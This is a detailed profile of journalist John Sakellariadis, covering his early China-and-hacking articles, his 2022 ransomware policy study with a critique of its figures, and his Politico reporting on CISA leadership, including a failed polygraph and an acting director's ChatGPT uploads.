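# John Sakellariadis: career and reporting as a Politico cybersecurity journalist

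## Who is John Sakellariadis, and how did he come to Politico?

John Sakellariadis is an American journalist who joined Politico, a Washington news organisation that covers politics and policy, as a cybersecurity reporter in August 2022. He mostly writes about how the US government defends its networks, responds to foreign hacking and uses artificial intelligence. People who follow cybercrime may know him instead for a study of ransomware published a few weeks before he started the job. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment for its return.

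The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) appears in Sakellariadis's work from 2020 onwards. Part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), it defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps protect critical infrastructure. Starks (2026), in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, reported in November that CISA was still run by an acting director, that his time limit in the role was running out and that no nominee was in sight.

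### Education and first articles

Sakellariadis has a bachelor's degree in History and Literature from Harvard and a master's in public policy from Columbia, according to the author note in *Behind the rise of ransomware* (2022), his study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. The same note lists a Fulbright grant for 2021-2022, which he spent studying European Union cybersecurity policy in Athens. An older biography on his author page at The China Project dates the Fulbright to 2020-2021 and describes the Columbia degree as one in international relations. The later Fulbright date is better supported because, according to a notice from August 2022, he had just returned from Athens. A postponement during the pandemic would explain the discrepancy, but that is a guess.

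Before Politico, he wrote for SupChina, the general online magazine Slate, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site from Recorded Future News. Martin Matishak, The Record's senior cybersecurity reporter, moved in the other direction, leaving Politico for Recorded Future News in 2021 after more than five years, according to The Record's page on him.

SupChina, later renamed The China Project, launched in 2016 to cover China in more depth than a general newspaper could. Its managers announced its closure on 7 November 2023, according to Kirk (2023) in *The China Project shuts down*. In the announcement, *Some sad news*, they wrote that critics in the United States and in China had each accused the outlet of working for the other side's government, that legal costs had piled up, and that investors and advertisers had become hard to attract.

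The author page lists seven pieces by Sakellariadis, from one on an Australian hacking accusation in June 2020 to one on an American intelligence warning that October. Nearly all concern China and computer security.

In *Australia's accusation of Chinese espionage sparks concern and confusion*, Sakellariadis examined a strange press conference held on 19 June 2020. Scott Morrison, then Australia's prime minister, announced that a sophisticated state-backed hacker was targeting the country's government and industry. He would not name the state, but he remarked that few had the ability, and observers had little doubt that he meant China. Sakellariadis compared the announcement with how victims normally make public accusations of hacking. Because hacking is covert, a victim has to collect and analyse evidence before blaming anyone, a process called attribution. The victim also decides whether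 to go public. Morrison's statement resembled an attribution and was accompanied by a technical advisory from Australia's signals intelligence agency, but Morrison identified no culprit. It was also hard to see what the hackers had done. They had not carried out a large data breach, and the advisory described no intent to disrupt or destroy anything.

The people he interviewed disagreed about the reason for the announcement. Jason Healey, a cyber conflict scholar at Columbia, saw it as a diplomatic signal to Beijing. Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto said it was a convenient way to argue for a harder line on China. Tom Uren of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thought China's spies were partly to blame because they preferred cheap methods to stealthy ones, so they got caught more often, and their decades of theft wore out other governments' patience. Milton Mueller of Georgia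 Tech objected to the announcement itself because it implied a serious attack when the details showed routine probing.

Sakellariadis reached a conclusion fairly close to Mueller's. He called Australia's approach "peculiar and perhaps ill-advised" and observed that no law or norm governs how states accuse each other of hacking. But he acknowledged that the headlines alone may have served as a warning. He also noted that the government announced $1 billion for cyber defence about ten days later.

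*After TikTok, what happens to internet freedom?* (2020) is more of an essay. President Trump had just threatened to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, then pressed for its sale to Microsoft instead. Sakellariadis weighed the threat against two principles that had guided American policy abroad for most of two decades: governments should not interfere with online commerce, and they should not censor what people do online. A ban would break with the first principle. It would also mean conceding that a foreign-owned app can be a tool of subversion, which is roughly how Beijing had long viewed American platforms.

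Sakellariadis found only partial precedents. Washington had already restricted the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, and the dating app Grindr while it had a Chinese owner. Those measures went through established review procedures or covered only federal networks and contracts, and they rested on straightforward concerns about espionage or infrastructure. The government had never blocked a mass-market consumer app nationwide. He was also unsure that a forced sale would help much. Russia had abused American-owned platforms during the 2016 election, so a new owner would not by itself end the manipulation, and the United States still had weak data privacy law. One of his interviewees, Michael Posner, had helped draft three of Hillary Clinton's speeches on internet freedom as a State Department official. Posner told him that he no longer believed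 an argument made in all three, that the remedy for bad speech is more good speech.

His two articles from that autumn are closer to the work of a Washington cyber reporter. *DOJ sanctions 5 Chinese hackers operating with 'tacit' state support* (2020) covered the Justice Department's criminal charges against five Chinese nationals accused of hacking more than 100 companies, though its headline used the word "sanctions". The case bore on a long-standing question about whether the group that researchers call APT41 worked for the Chinese state or for itself.

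Sakellariadis laid out the evidence on each side. Between July 2017 and January 2019, the hackers broke into three software companies and took over the servers that send out automatic updates, which let them deliver malicious code to millions of machines. They then targeted only a small number of those machines, which looked like spying, since thieves after money would have had reason to use far more. In an intercepted message, one of the hackers also boasted of being close to China's Ministry of State Security. But the victims included video game companies, an odd target for an intelligence service, and the indictments did not prove any formal tie to the government. Sakellariadis noted that the prosecutor who described the hackers as proxies for Beijing offered this as a conclusion one could draw, not as part of the charges.

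*NSA warns of Chinese hacking in hopes of stirring U.S. defenders to action* (2020) followed a month later. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence, had published a list of 25 software flaws that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were exploiting, all of which already had patches. Sakellariadis compared the list with a September advisory from CISA and found the NSA's three highest-priority flaws in both. He inferred that some organisations had ignored CISA, and that the NSA was repeating the message in the hope that its own reputation would persuade them to act. He also noted that CISA had blamed the Ministry of State Security by name, while the NSA wrote only of "state-sponsored hackers", which could include private contractors, so it was unclear whether the two agencies were describing the same group.

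That is careful work for a short news item. Governments hold most of the evidence on state hacking, so a reporter often has little to go on except the documents they choose to release. Comparing those documents line by line is one of the few checks a reporter can make.

### The Fulbright year and the move to Politico

Another of his SupChina articles covered a European court ruling on data privacy and what it might mean for Chinese companies such as TikTok, so he had some interest in European rules before he went to Athens. Besides EU policy, he also worked on an Atlantic Council study during the grant period. Its footnotes record interviews with threat analysts and a ransom negotiator between November 2021 and March 2022, in the middle of that period. The council's Cyber Statecraft Initiative published the study on 2 August 2022. Healey, whom he had interviewed about Australia two years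 earlier, was a senior fellow there.

Politico hired him that same month. Roush (2022), in *Politico hires Sakellariadis to cover cybersecurity*, announced the appointment on Monday 22 August on Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, and wrote that Sakellariadis had started on Monday. The notice mentioned his Fulbright year, two degrees, bylines in Slate and The Record, and ransomware study, but no earlier staff job in journalism.

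Sakellariadis joined a newsroom that was reorganising. In January 2022, managing editor Sudeep Reddy announced a joint technology and cybersecurity team under editor Heidi Vogt and listed ransomware among the debates it covered, Roush reported in *Politico merges tech and cyber teams, hires deputy editor* (2022). Sakellariadis's recent study of ransomware fitted that description well, though Politico gave no reasons for hiring him.

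He soon left the technology side. On 20 September, less than a month after the hiring notice, Politico promoted Vogt, a former foreign correspondent in Africa and Afghanistan for the Wall Street Journal and the Associated Press, to national security editor. According to the memo published in *Vogt, tech and cybersecurity editor at Politico, becomes national security editor* (Roush, 2022), she would bring cybersecurity reporters Maggie Miller, Eric Geller and Sakellariadis with her. He then covered hacking from a desk that also dealt with the Pentagon and foreign policy, which made it easier to treat a breach as a national security matter as well as a technology story.

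### The cybersecurity newsletter

Politico's cybersecurity reporters also produce a cybersecurity policy newsletter called Morning Cybersecurity, often shortened to Morning Cyber. It has also appeared as Weekly Cybersecurity. Its subject suggests that its readers are specialists, such as officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and people at security companies, who already know what CISA is and want the latest news about it.

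Writing the newsletter is usually one part of a reporter's job. Sam Sabin wrote it until the summer of 2022, when she left to write a competing one, Axios Codebook, as Roush reported in *Axios hires Politico's Sabin to cover cybersecurity* (2022). Her departure became public on 18 July, five weeks before the notice of Sakellariadis's arrival. It is unclear whether Sakellariadis replaced her. Roush described him only as a reporter on the cybersecurity beat and did not connect him with the newsletter, and Miller and Geller were both on the team and could have taken it over.

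By late 2024, Sakellariadis was writing at least some editions of the newsletter. A repost of a December 2024 edition carries his byline "with help from" Maggie Miller. In newsletters of this kind, that wording normally means that the named author put the edition together and was responsible for it, while a colleague contributed items. It is unclear from this one edition how often he took the lead or whether Miller led in other weeks.

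In March 2025 the job went to Dana Nickel, who had been a digital producer at Politico since February 2023. Roush (2025), in *Politico taps Nickel to cover cybersecurity*, wrote that she was now covering the beat and "anchoring" the newsletter, meaning that she was its regular lead author. The announcement did not mention Sakellariadis, and other reporters can still contribute to a newsletter after a new anchor takes over. His job title at the end of 2026, and whether he still works for Politico, remain unconfirmed.

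## What did he argue in his 2022 study of ransomware?

*Behind the rise of ransomware*, an Atlantic Council study, is Sakellariadis's longest published statement of his own policy views. He wrote it after a surge of attacks in 2021, including one on the fuel pipeline operator Colonial Pipeline. He attributed the surge to criminals switching from infecting individuals at random to extorting organisations. He also thought that the government could not get rid of the problem quickly and should plan to manage it for years.

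Ransomware usually encrypts a victim's files, and the criminal then offers to sell the victim the key that restores them. The crime dates back to 1989, when a biologist named Joseph Popp mailed infected floppy disks to AIDS researchers. Popp sent out 20,000 disks and demanded between $189 and $378, payable to a post office box in Panama, according to *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Koven* (Koven, 2022). Koven led threat intelligence at Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, and gave the testimony to a Senate committee two months before the study came out.

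### From individuals to organisations

Before 2016, most ransomware gangs infected as many people as they could, asked most of them for between $75 and $750, and rarely negotiated. The CryptoLocker gang made $27 million this way in two months of 2013, even though only 30% of its victims paid. It had an enormous supply of victims because it also controlled one of the world's largest botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The software was often crude. As late as 2018, researchers were finding ransomware with such basic encryption flaws that victims could recover their data without paying.

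Sakellariadis described several pressures that pushed criminals towards bigger targets. Banks were getting better at stopping fraud, and the black-market price of a stolen credit card fell from $25 in 2011 to $6 in 2016, so extortion looked more attractive. Antivirus companies were also getting better at protecting individual machines. Robert McArdle of the security company Trend Micro told him that gangs responded by taking over administrator accounts inside a network, which let them switch off the defences. McArdle guessed that they then realised they could use the same access to encrypt thousands of machines at once. Sakellariadis treated this as speculation and acknowledged that the exact sequence remains unclear.

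He called the new method targeted ransomware, in which criminals break into one organisation's network and extort it. SamSam, the first group to use only this method, appeared in the winter of 2015. Established cybercrime gangs adopted it between 2017 and 2019, and by 2018, 81% of ransomware attacks were on businesses.

An organisation can pay far more than an individual, so each one is worth a criminal's time. Criminals began to look up victims in business databases and search stolen files for financial and insurance records to work out how much they could demand. From late 2019 they also threatened to publish stolen data, a tactic known as double extortion. Within two years the share of attacks involving such a threat rose from under 5% to about 70%. But the negotiators, analysts and insurers whom Sakellariadis interviewed insisted that most victims cared more about restoring their operations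 than about leaks.

Larger ransoms also paid for specialisation. Access brokers break into networks and sell the way in to other criminals, advertising the victim's revenue and the level of access. In ransomware-as-a-service, a core group maintains the software while partners called affiliates carry out the attacks. Koven said affiliates usually receive 30% to 90% of the ransom. A member of the REvil gang said it had sixty affiliates at one point. The Conti gang employed between 65 and 100 salaried staff and had a human resources department and a holiday policy.

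### What his figures can show

Sakellariadis relied heavily on figures from Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to attacks, and Chainalysis. In Coveware's data, the average ransom payment rose from less than $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to nearly $240,000 in the third quarter of 2020. Chainalysis traced less than $25 million to ransomware addresses in 2016 and about $692 million in 2020.

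Both multiples are less reliable than they look. Coveware's average includes only payments the company knows about, and a few very large ones can change it substantially. The average had fallen to $139,739 in Coveware's *Ransomware attackers down shift to ‘Mid-Game’ hunting in Q3 2021* (2021), the report that Sakellariadis cited for the series. It rose to $322,168 the next quarter, according to Coveware's *Law enforcement pressure forces ransomware groups to refine tactics in Q4 2021* (2022). From the same starting point, the increase is about 23-fold by the third quarter of 2021 and 54-fold by the fourth. Both figures were available before he published. The rise is steep with any of these end points, but the "fortyfold" figure depends on which quarter is chosen.

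Chainalysis, which looks at payments instead of clients, found much smaller sums than Coveware. Koven gave an average of $88,000 and a median of about $4,000 for 2020, while Coveware's median was above $100,000 by the third quarter of that year. The figures probably differ because organisations that hire a response firm tend to be larger, while Chainalysis also counts small payments from small victims.

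The Chainalysis totals have a different problem. They keep growing because the company can count a payment only after linking the receiving address to ransomware, often long after the payment was made. Forkast, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the total for 2020 was first $350 million and then almost doubled. Sakellariadis used the higher figure.

His starting figure for 2016 is even less certain. Elsewhere in the study he mentioned an FBI report of $209 million in ransom payments in the first three months of 2016. At that pace, the year's total would have been about $836 million, more than Chainalysis had found for 2020, and the 28-fold increase would disappear. Sakellariadis acknowledged that the early data probably missed a great deal and argued that the later data did too, but he did not try to reconcile the FBI figure with his starting figure.

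The evidence is better for a change in the kind of victim. Between 2018 and 2020, ransomware complaints to the FBI rose by 65.7% and reported losses by 705%, so the average loss per complaint grew almost fivefold, as one would expect if criminals were moving from individuals to organisations. The size of the whole market was much harder to establish, which was one of his main criticisms of the data.

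### Why he expected ransomware to last

Sakellariadis named three conditions that keep ransomware going. All three predate targeted ransomware, and he thought fixing even one would take years.

Many organisations are poorly defended, especially small and medium-sized ones. In a 2020 survey of 3,000 small businesses in the United States and Britain, 20% had no security software on their computers and 43% had no cyber defence plan. He attributed this partly to carelessness, but also to the thin margins of many small organisations and to software companies, which often charge extra for basic security features. Those companies also bear no liability when criminals use a flaw in their product to attack a customer, so they have little reason to improve security.

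Sakellariadis argued that loosely regulated cryptocurrency gives ransomware criminals a way to collect ransoms. He explained that some other fraudsters can use banks because they trick people into making payments that look legitimate to the bank. A ransom victim knows what the payment is for, so they would have to lie to the bank or find one willing to take part.

Koven told the Senate that cryptocurrency does not enable ransomware, since the crime existed long before it, and that public transaction records help investigators trace payments. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing them, so it has an interest in the argument. Popp's floppy-disk scheme shows that extortion is possible without cryptocurrency, but it sought only a few hundred dollars at a time, so it is poor evidence that criminals could collect millions of dollars across borders by money order.

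Sakellariadis supported tighter regulation but expected it to have limited effect. When large exchanges strengthened their checks, criminals moved to unlicensed exchanges and private brokers, and ransomware profits kept growing. Blocking a payment can also hurt the victim, who may never receive the decryption key.

Safe jurisdictions protect the criminals themselves. Chainalysis estimated that 74% of ransomware revenue in 2021 went to groups very likely linked to Russia, and Sakellariadis thought the war in Ukraine had made Russian cooperation even less likely. International cooperation still looks uncertain. The Counter Ransomware Initiative, an intergovernmental effort against ransomware, met quietly in Singapore in October 2026. In *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?*, Pérez-Alonso (2026) questioned whether the initiative had enough momentum.

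Police operations may have achieved more than he expected, though. American authorities disrupted the ALPHV/BlackCat gang in December 2023, and American and British authorities disrupted LockBit two months later. Reported payments then fell from a record of about $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024, according to *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. These figures come from reports by banks and other financial firms, which are incomplete and include some attempted payments. The number of incidents fell by only 2%, so the police operations may have cut criminals' income without greatly reducing the number of attacks.

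### Three proposals

His first proposal was a law requiring every organisation based in the United States to report a ransom payment to CISA within 72 hours. The report would include the amount, the date, the cryptocurrency addresses, and the victim's size and industry. CISA would pass anonymised reports to the FBI and publish the data every quarter, and regulators could not use a report as grounds for action against the victim. Sakellariadis credited the idea to the Ransomware Task Force, an earlier expert group. By one CISA estimate, the government heard about only a quarter of ransomware attacks.

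Congress had already passed a narrower law in 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Sakellariadis called it a step forward but objected that it covers only critical infrastructure sectors, so it would leave out many victims and not show how much money criminals were making. He wanted the government to judge its own success by total ransom payments. Otherwise, he argued, it might mistake a lull in attacks on pipelines and hospitals for an overall decline in ransomware.

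The other two proposals were about money for smaller organisations:

- **Tax relief for basic security.** Organisations would qualify by taking steps such as keeping backups, writing a plan for responding to attacks and requiring more than a password for remote access to important systems.
- **A tax credit for security staff.** It would reward organisations for hiring or keeping people with security skills, including existing employees who had learned them through part-time courses. The model was an existing credit for employers who hire people facing barriers to work.

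To support the tax relief, he cited a study by the Cyentia Institute and Arete in which victims who had at least partly adopted multifactor authentication (an extra login step) were 12.5% less likely to pay the ransom. Victims who could recover their data were 19.7% less likely to pay. These effects are modest and concern payment after an attack, so they do not show that the same measures prevent attacks. Well-run organisations may also be more likely to have backups and to refuse to pay. Sakellariadis did not estimate the cost of either tax measure.

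He considered the objection that the government would struggle to enforce mandatory reporting, because some organisations would not know about the rule and others would not want to share sensitive information with the government. He replied that critics were thinking of data breach laws, under which companies can argue about whether anyone gained access to personal data, whereas they could not argue about whether they had paid a ransom. He expected most organisations to comply if victims received legal protection and tax benefits.

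That deals with ambiguity better than with secrecy. A company can know that it has paid and still prefer to tell nobody. Internal chats leaked in 2026 from a gang called Silent Ransom Group identified several victims that had paid to keep their incidents out of public view, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Anonymised reporting might have reassured some of them. But Sakellariadis proposed no penalty for staying silent, and a tax benefit may give a company that has just paid for secrecy little reason to report.

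*Ransomware's rise*, a post by the antivirus company Avast that Security Boulevard republished, recommended the study to managers and summarised its proposals without challenging them. It is unclear whether either tax proposal found support in Congress.

### Payments and the reporting law in 2026

Total ransom payments, the measure Sakellariadis preferred, have been fairly flat lately. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. That is 8% below its 2024 total, but the 2025 figure is a first count, while the 2024 figure had already been revised from $813 million to $892 million. Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million. It has also raised its older totals and now puts both 2020 and 2021 above $820 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments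 Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, so the $692 million in the study is out of date.

Individual payments are now much larger. In the third quarter of 2026, the average payment in cases that Coveware handled was $1,025,278, more than four times the peak that Sakellariadis cited, and the median was $400,000. These figures still vary sharply between quarters. The average had fallen by 45% from the previous quarter, while the median had risen by 167%.

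Most victims now refuse to pay. Coveware's clients resolved nearly 80% of incidents without paying a ransom, which the firm attributed partly to criminals relying on stolen data alone. When a victim can restore its systems and the criminals can offer only a promise to delete the stolen files, paying looks like a bad deal. The people Sakellariadis interviewed in 2021 and 2022 had made a similar point about what hurts victims most.

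His preferred measure, ransom payments, misses some of the harm. Claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025 while payments stayed roughly level, and Connolly (2026) reported in *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* that activity had since reached new highs. The Record noted that the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover alone did more than $2.5 billion in economic damage. That is about three times the ransoms Chainalysis traced worldwide that year. Payments are a good guide to criminals' income, but a government that tracked only payments could miss a great deal of damage to victims.

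CIRCIA's reporting requirements were still not in force in November 2026. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. In July 2026, after a DHS shutdown had added to the delays, it was aiming to finish in September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

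Once the rule takes effect, the organisations it covers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The payment deadline is stricter than the one Sakellariadis proposed, but it will apply to far fewer organisations. Many commenters on the draft wanted the rule to cover even fewer. For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

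## What has he reported on at Politico?

Sakellariadis's best-documented stories at Politico are about the leadership of CISA, the agency he had argued in a 2022 study should collect a report of every ransom payment in the country. In December 2025 he reported that its acting director had failed a polygraph, and a month later he reported that the same official had uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT. Members of Congress from both parties cited him by name when they demanded explanations. Those citations help establish which stories are his, because other news outlets usually credit Politico without naming the reporter.

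### Cloud security and Change Healthcare

Politico reported in March 2023 that the White House was starting the first comprehensive national plan to regulate how cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle protect their systems. Governments and businesses had spent two decades moving sensitive data onto these companies' servers, and the White House now worried that the cloud was becoming a huge vulnerability, according to *US Plans More Regulations to Improve Cloud Security*, a summary of the article on the technology news site Slashdot. Slashdot did not name the reporter, so Sakellariadis's authorship is unconfirmed.

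The Biden administration had released its National Cybersecurity Strategy on 2 March. Williams (2023) wrote in *White House Releases National Cybersecurity Strategy*, a summary from the law firm Mayer Brown, that the strategy was meant to shift responsibility for defence towards the companies best able to take it on, and that it gave particular attention to cloud services.

Less seems to have come of this than "comprehensive" suggested. In January 2024 the administration wanted cloud providers to investigate and report foreign clients who were developing AI applications on their platforms, according to *Biden administration wants cloud providers like Amazon and Microsoft to investigate* (Rozen and Hawkins, 2024). That rule mostly concerns who rents the computers, and only indirectly how well the providers protect them. In September 2025, *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a paper hosted by Vanderbilt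 University, still described the $600 billion market as "unregulated". The paper is largely about weak competition, so its description doesn't prove that cloud providers faced no security rules.

The ransomware attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 was closer to Sakellariadis's earlier research. Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, handles insurance checks, prescriptions and claims for much of American medicine. It processes 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three patient records, according to the American Hospital Association. On 21 February the ALPHV/BlackCat gang encrypted a large part of its systems, and the association said every hospital in the country felt the effects directly or indirectly. American authorities had disrupted the gang two months earlier but had not stopped it.

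The American Hospital Association's *AHA Advisories and Actions to Keep Members Informed* lists press coverage that includes a Reuters story of 5 March about the government speeding up some payments to hospitals. Sakellariadis covered cybersecurity for Politico at the time, but it is unclear which of Politico's stories on the attack he wrote.

### The failed polygraph at CISA

His authorship of Politico's polygraph story, published on 21 December 2025, is much clearer. Two days after it appeared, three senior House Democrats cited it under his name in a letter to Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security (Thompson, Himes and Swalwell, 2025).

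The story concerned Madhu Gottumukkala, a former chief information officer of South Dakota who had become CISA's deputy director in 2025 and its acting director that May. That summer he asked to see intelligence that another agency had shared with CISA under a controlled access program, which has especially tight restrictions. The other agency required anyone at CISA seeking access to show a need to know and pass a counterintelligence polygraph.

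Staff told Gottumukkala about these conditions and pointed out that earlier leaders had not sought access because their jobs did not depend on it. A senior official turned down his first request. CISA approved a second one on condition that he pass the polygraph, which he took in July and failed. On 1 August, DHS suspended the security clearances of staff involved, accusing them of giving him false information about whether he needed to take the test. DHS put them on leave three days later.

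DHS spokesperson Tricia McLaughlin gave a different account, saying that Gottumukkala had taken an "unsanctioned" polygraph and that the staff who arranged it had misled the agency's new leadership, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025). She did not say he had passed in the remarks Axios quoted, but Fox News reported that DHS disputed that he had failed.

Gottumukkala addressed the matter before Congress in January 2026. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, summarised his testimony as a denial that he had failed. TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a less direct answer, that he did not "accept the premise of that characterization".

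The dispute is mainly about whether the polygraph was a real requirement. DHS had reason to investigate the staff if they had invented or exaggerated it, but if it was real, DHS had suspended people for following the rules. Thompson and his colleagues called such tests standard practice for special access. They demanded a briefing by 9 January and the removal of any damaging material from the employees' records. They also noted that DHS routinely polygraphed staff to find out who was talking to journalists.

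On 13 March, five House Democrats asked two inspectors general to investigate, in a letter released by the Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw (2026). They objected that Gottumukkala had sent the matter to a newly created internal unit instead of an independent watchdog. They cited Sakellariadis's article in three footnotes, one for the claim that Gottumukkala had failed two polygraphs. The claim about a second test probably did not originate with Sakellariadis. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers seek watchdog probe into former acting CISA chief’s polygraph failures* (2026) described Politico's reporting as covering one test, and traced the other to information given to House Homeland Security Committee staff.

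The Democrats were not entirely consistent either. In a December letter, Thompson and his colleagues, including Eric Swalwell, questioned whether Gottumukkala needed to see the intelligence. The March group, which also included Swalwell, wrote in its letter that Gottumukkala had a "bona fide need" to see it as acting director.

Later in March, DHS dropped its investigation and cleared the staff. Politico again reported the news first, and two DHS officials confirmed it anonymously to another outlet, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS drops investigation into former acting CISA chief’s failed polygraph exam* (2026). The investigation had covered seven people by then, and some may have already resigned. Publicly, DHS said only that the investigation had concluded and that it had handled the matter internally. Clearing the staff leaves very little support for DHS's accusation that they had misled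 their boss, though it does not prove every detail of the December story.

### The acting director and ChatGPT

On 27 January 2026, while those employees were still on leave, Sakellariadis reported that Gottumukkala had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. He cited four unnamed DHS officials. None of the documents was classified, but TechRepublic reported that they were marked "for official use only", a label the government uses for unclassified material that is not meant for public release.

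At the time, DHS blocked ChatGPT for most employees because it worried that the service might keep or reuse sensitive information. Staff could use approved alternatives, including DHSChat, an internal chatbot that kept whatever they typed inside federal networks. Three of the four officials said Gottumukkala had personally asked for special permission to use ChatGPT soon after he arrived in May. He made the request to the office of CISA's chief information officer, according to Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*. One official said Gottumukkala had "forced CISA's hand" and then abused the access.

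Security sensors detected the uploads in August and set off several automated warnings meant to stop government material from leaking. One official counted several in the first week of the month alone. Senior DHS officials then began a review into whether the uploads had harmed government security or broken department policy. Joseph Mazzara, then the department's acting general counsel, and Antoine McCord, its chief information officer, helped assess any damage.

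Gottumukkala went over the uploads with senior DHS officials. He also met CISA's chief information officer, Bob Costello, and its chief counsel, Spencer Fisher, to discuss how to handle documents with this marking. Under DHS policy, an exposure of this kind can lead to anything from retraining to the loss of a security clearance. DHS has not made the review's conclusions public.

It is hard to say how much harm the uploads did. Anything a user puts into the public version of ChatGPT goes to OpenAI, which may use it to improve the service. The government therefore lost control of the documents, and the person who uploaded them led the agency that is supposed to help others avoid such mistakes. Mediaite wrote that all uploaded material can be used in responses to the app's 700 million users, which makes the exposure sound more immediate than it was. Neither outlet reported that any other user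 had seen the documents.

CISA did not deny that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT. Its public affairs director, Marci McCarthy, said he had permission to use it "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". She described the permission as a temporary exception that some other employees also had. CISA again called it a temporary exception in a statement the day after the article came out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026).

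McCarthy did dispute the dates, saying Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, whereas Sakellariadis's sources placed the warnings in August. The sensors may have flagged the uploads late, or one side may have the dates wrong. The review or the alert logs could presumably settle this.

A bigger gap in CISA's reply is whether Gottumukkala had permission to give ChatGPT files marked "for official use only". The parts of McCarthy's statement that TechRepublic and Mediaite quoted covered only permission to use ChatGPT. The advocacy group Public Citizen went further than CISA's quoted statements in *CISA Leadership’s ChatGPT Security Lapse Demands Public Hearing*, writing that Gottumukkala "was authorized to upload" the contracting material.

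The term "shadow AI" in Bloomberg Law's headline is also an awkward fit, because it normally refers to staff using AI tools without their employer's approval. The exception gave Gottumukkala approval, at least for the tool, so a stricter ban on unapproved software would not have stopped him.

Four sources are a decent number for a story like this, but anonymous officials in a divided agency may have had their own reasons to damage its leader. CISA's confirmation that he had used ChatGPT under an exception therefore makes the story much stronger. The number of warnings, the "abused" remark and the account of how the review proceeded still come only from the officials.

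### Grassley's questions and Gottumukkala's move

Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February. Grassley (2026) cited Sakellariadis's article by name and put eight questions to him, with a deadline of 19 February. He wanted to know:

- whether each allegation was accurate
- why Gottumukkala had sought permission to use ChatGPT
- what the "short-term and limited" scope was, and what his use had actually been
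- what guidance he had received
- which documents he had uploaded, with copies
- what the internal review had found, in unredacted form
- whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the documents
- whether he was still using the public version for government business

The answers about guidance would help show whether the permission covered the documents, and the answer about OpenAI would show whether anyone had tried to get them back.

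Public Citizen wanted the Senate to go further and question Gottumukkala at a public hearing. Its technology advocate, J.B. Branch, called the uploads "a fireable offense", although he blamed failures of procurement and governance as well as Gottumukkala's judgment.

No public reply to Grassley's February letter about ChatGPT has surfaced, though CISA may have answered him privately. In June, Grassley (2026) wrote to CISA again about a contractor's employee who had reportedly left passwords and cloud keys for CISA systems in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. He mentioned the February letter but not a reply.

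About a week after the February deadline, Gottumukkala left CISA to become director of strategic implementation at DHS headquarters. Nick Andersen, the agency's top cybersecurity official, replaced him as acting director. ABC News first reported the move. According to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026), a senior DHS official praised Gottumukkala for doing "a remarkable job in a thankless task" and linked the new role to Noem's campaign against waste, fraud and abuse.

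DHS did not say that Politico's reporting led to Gottumukkala's move, though the timing suggests it. There were other possible reasons: CISA had lost at least a third of its staff in a year, and Axios described growing concern about whether he was qualified to lead it. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA acting director moved to new DHS role* (2026) mentioned the polygraph and ChatGPT stories along with a third Politico report, about his part in a January order to reassign Costello, but did not name that report's author. Other political appointees had blocked his attempt to remove Costello, according to TechRepublic. Costello received new reassignment orders in late February, at almost the same time as Gottumukkala's own move.

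### Claude Mythos and the White House

Sakellariadis's other confirmed AI story of 2026 was about policy towards a new model. On 7 April, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and limited it to selected customers. It said the model could surpass human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fortune (2026) reported the claim ten days later, ahead of a meeting between the White House chief of staff and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Some industry experts suspected a marketing ploy, but David Sacks, a former White House AI and cryptocurrency czar and frequent critic of Anthropic, said people should take the warning seriously.

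Sakellariadis then wrote an article with Aaron Mak and Dana Nickel, the lead author of Politico's cybersecurity newsletter. They reported that technology companies were quietly meeting with the White House about AI and cybersecurity, particularly Mythos. Frank Cilluffo, who directs the McCrary Institute, a cybersecurity research centre at Auburn University, named all three reporters in *Director’s note* and welcomed the news of the meetings. He added that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, was consulting more widely, especially with companies that own or run critical infrastructure. The exact date of the Politico article, its sources and Sakellariadis's share of the work are unclear.

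Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* also reported that the White House was convening industry meetings, but expected them to be hard to turn into policy. It quoted Jen Easterly, a former CISA director, who thought the agency could play a critical part in coordinating the response to Mythos. That would be hard for CISA, which has a third fewer staff and no permanent director.

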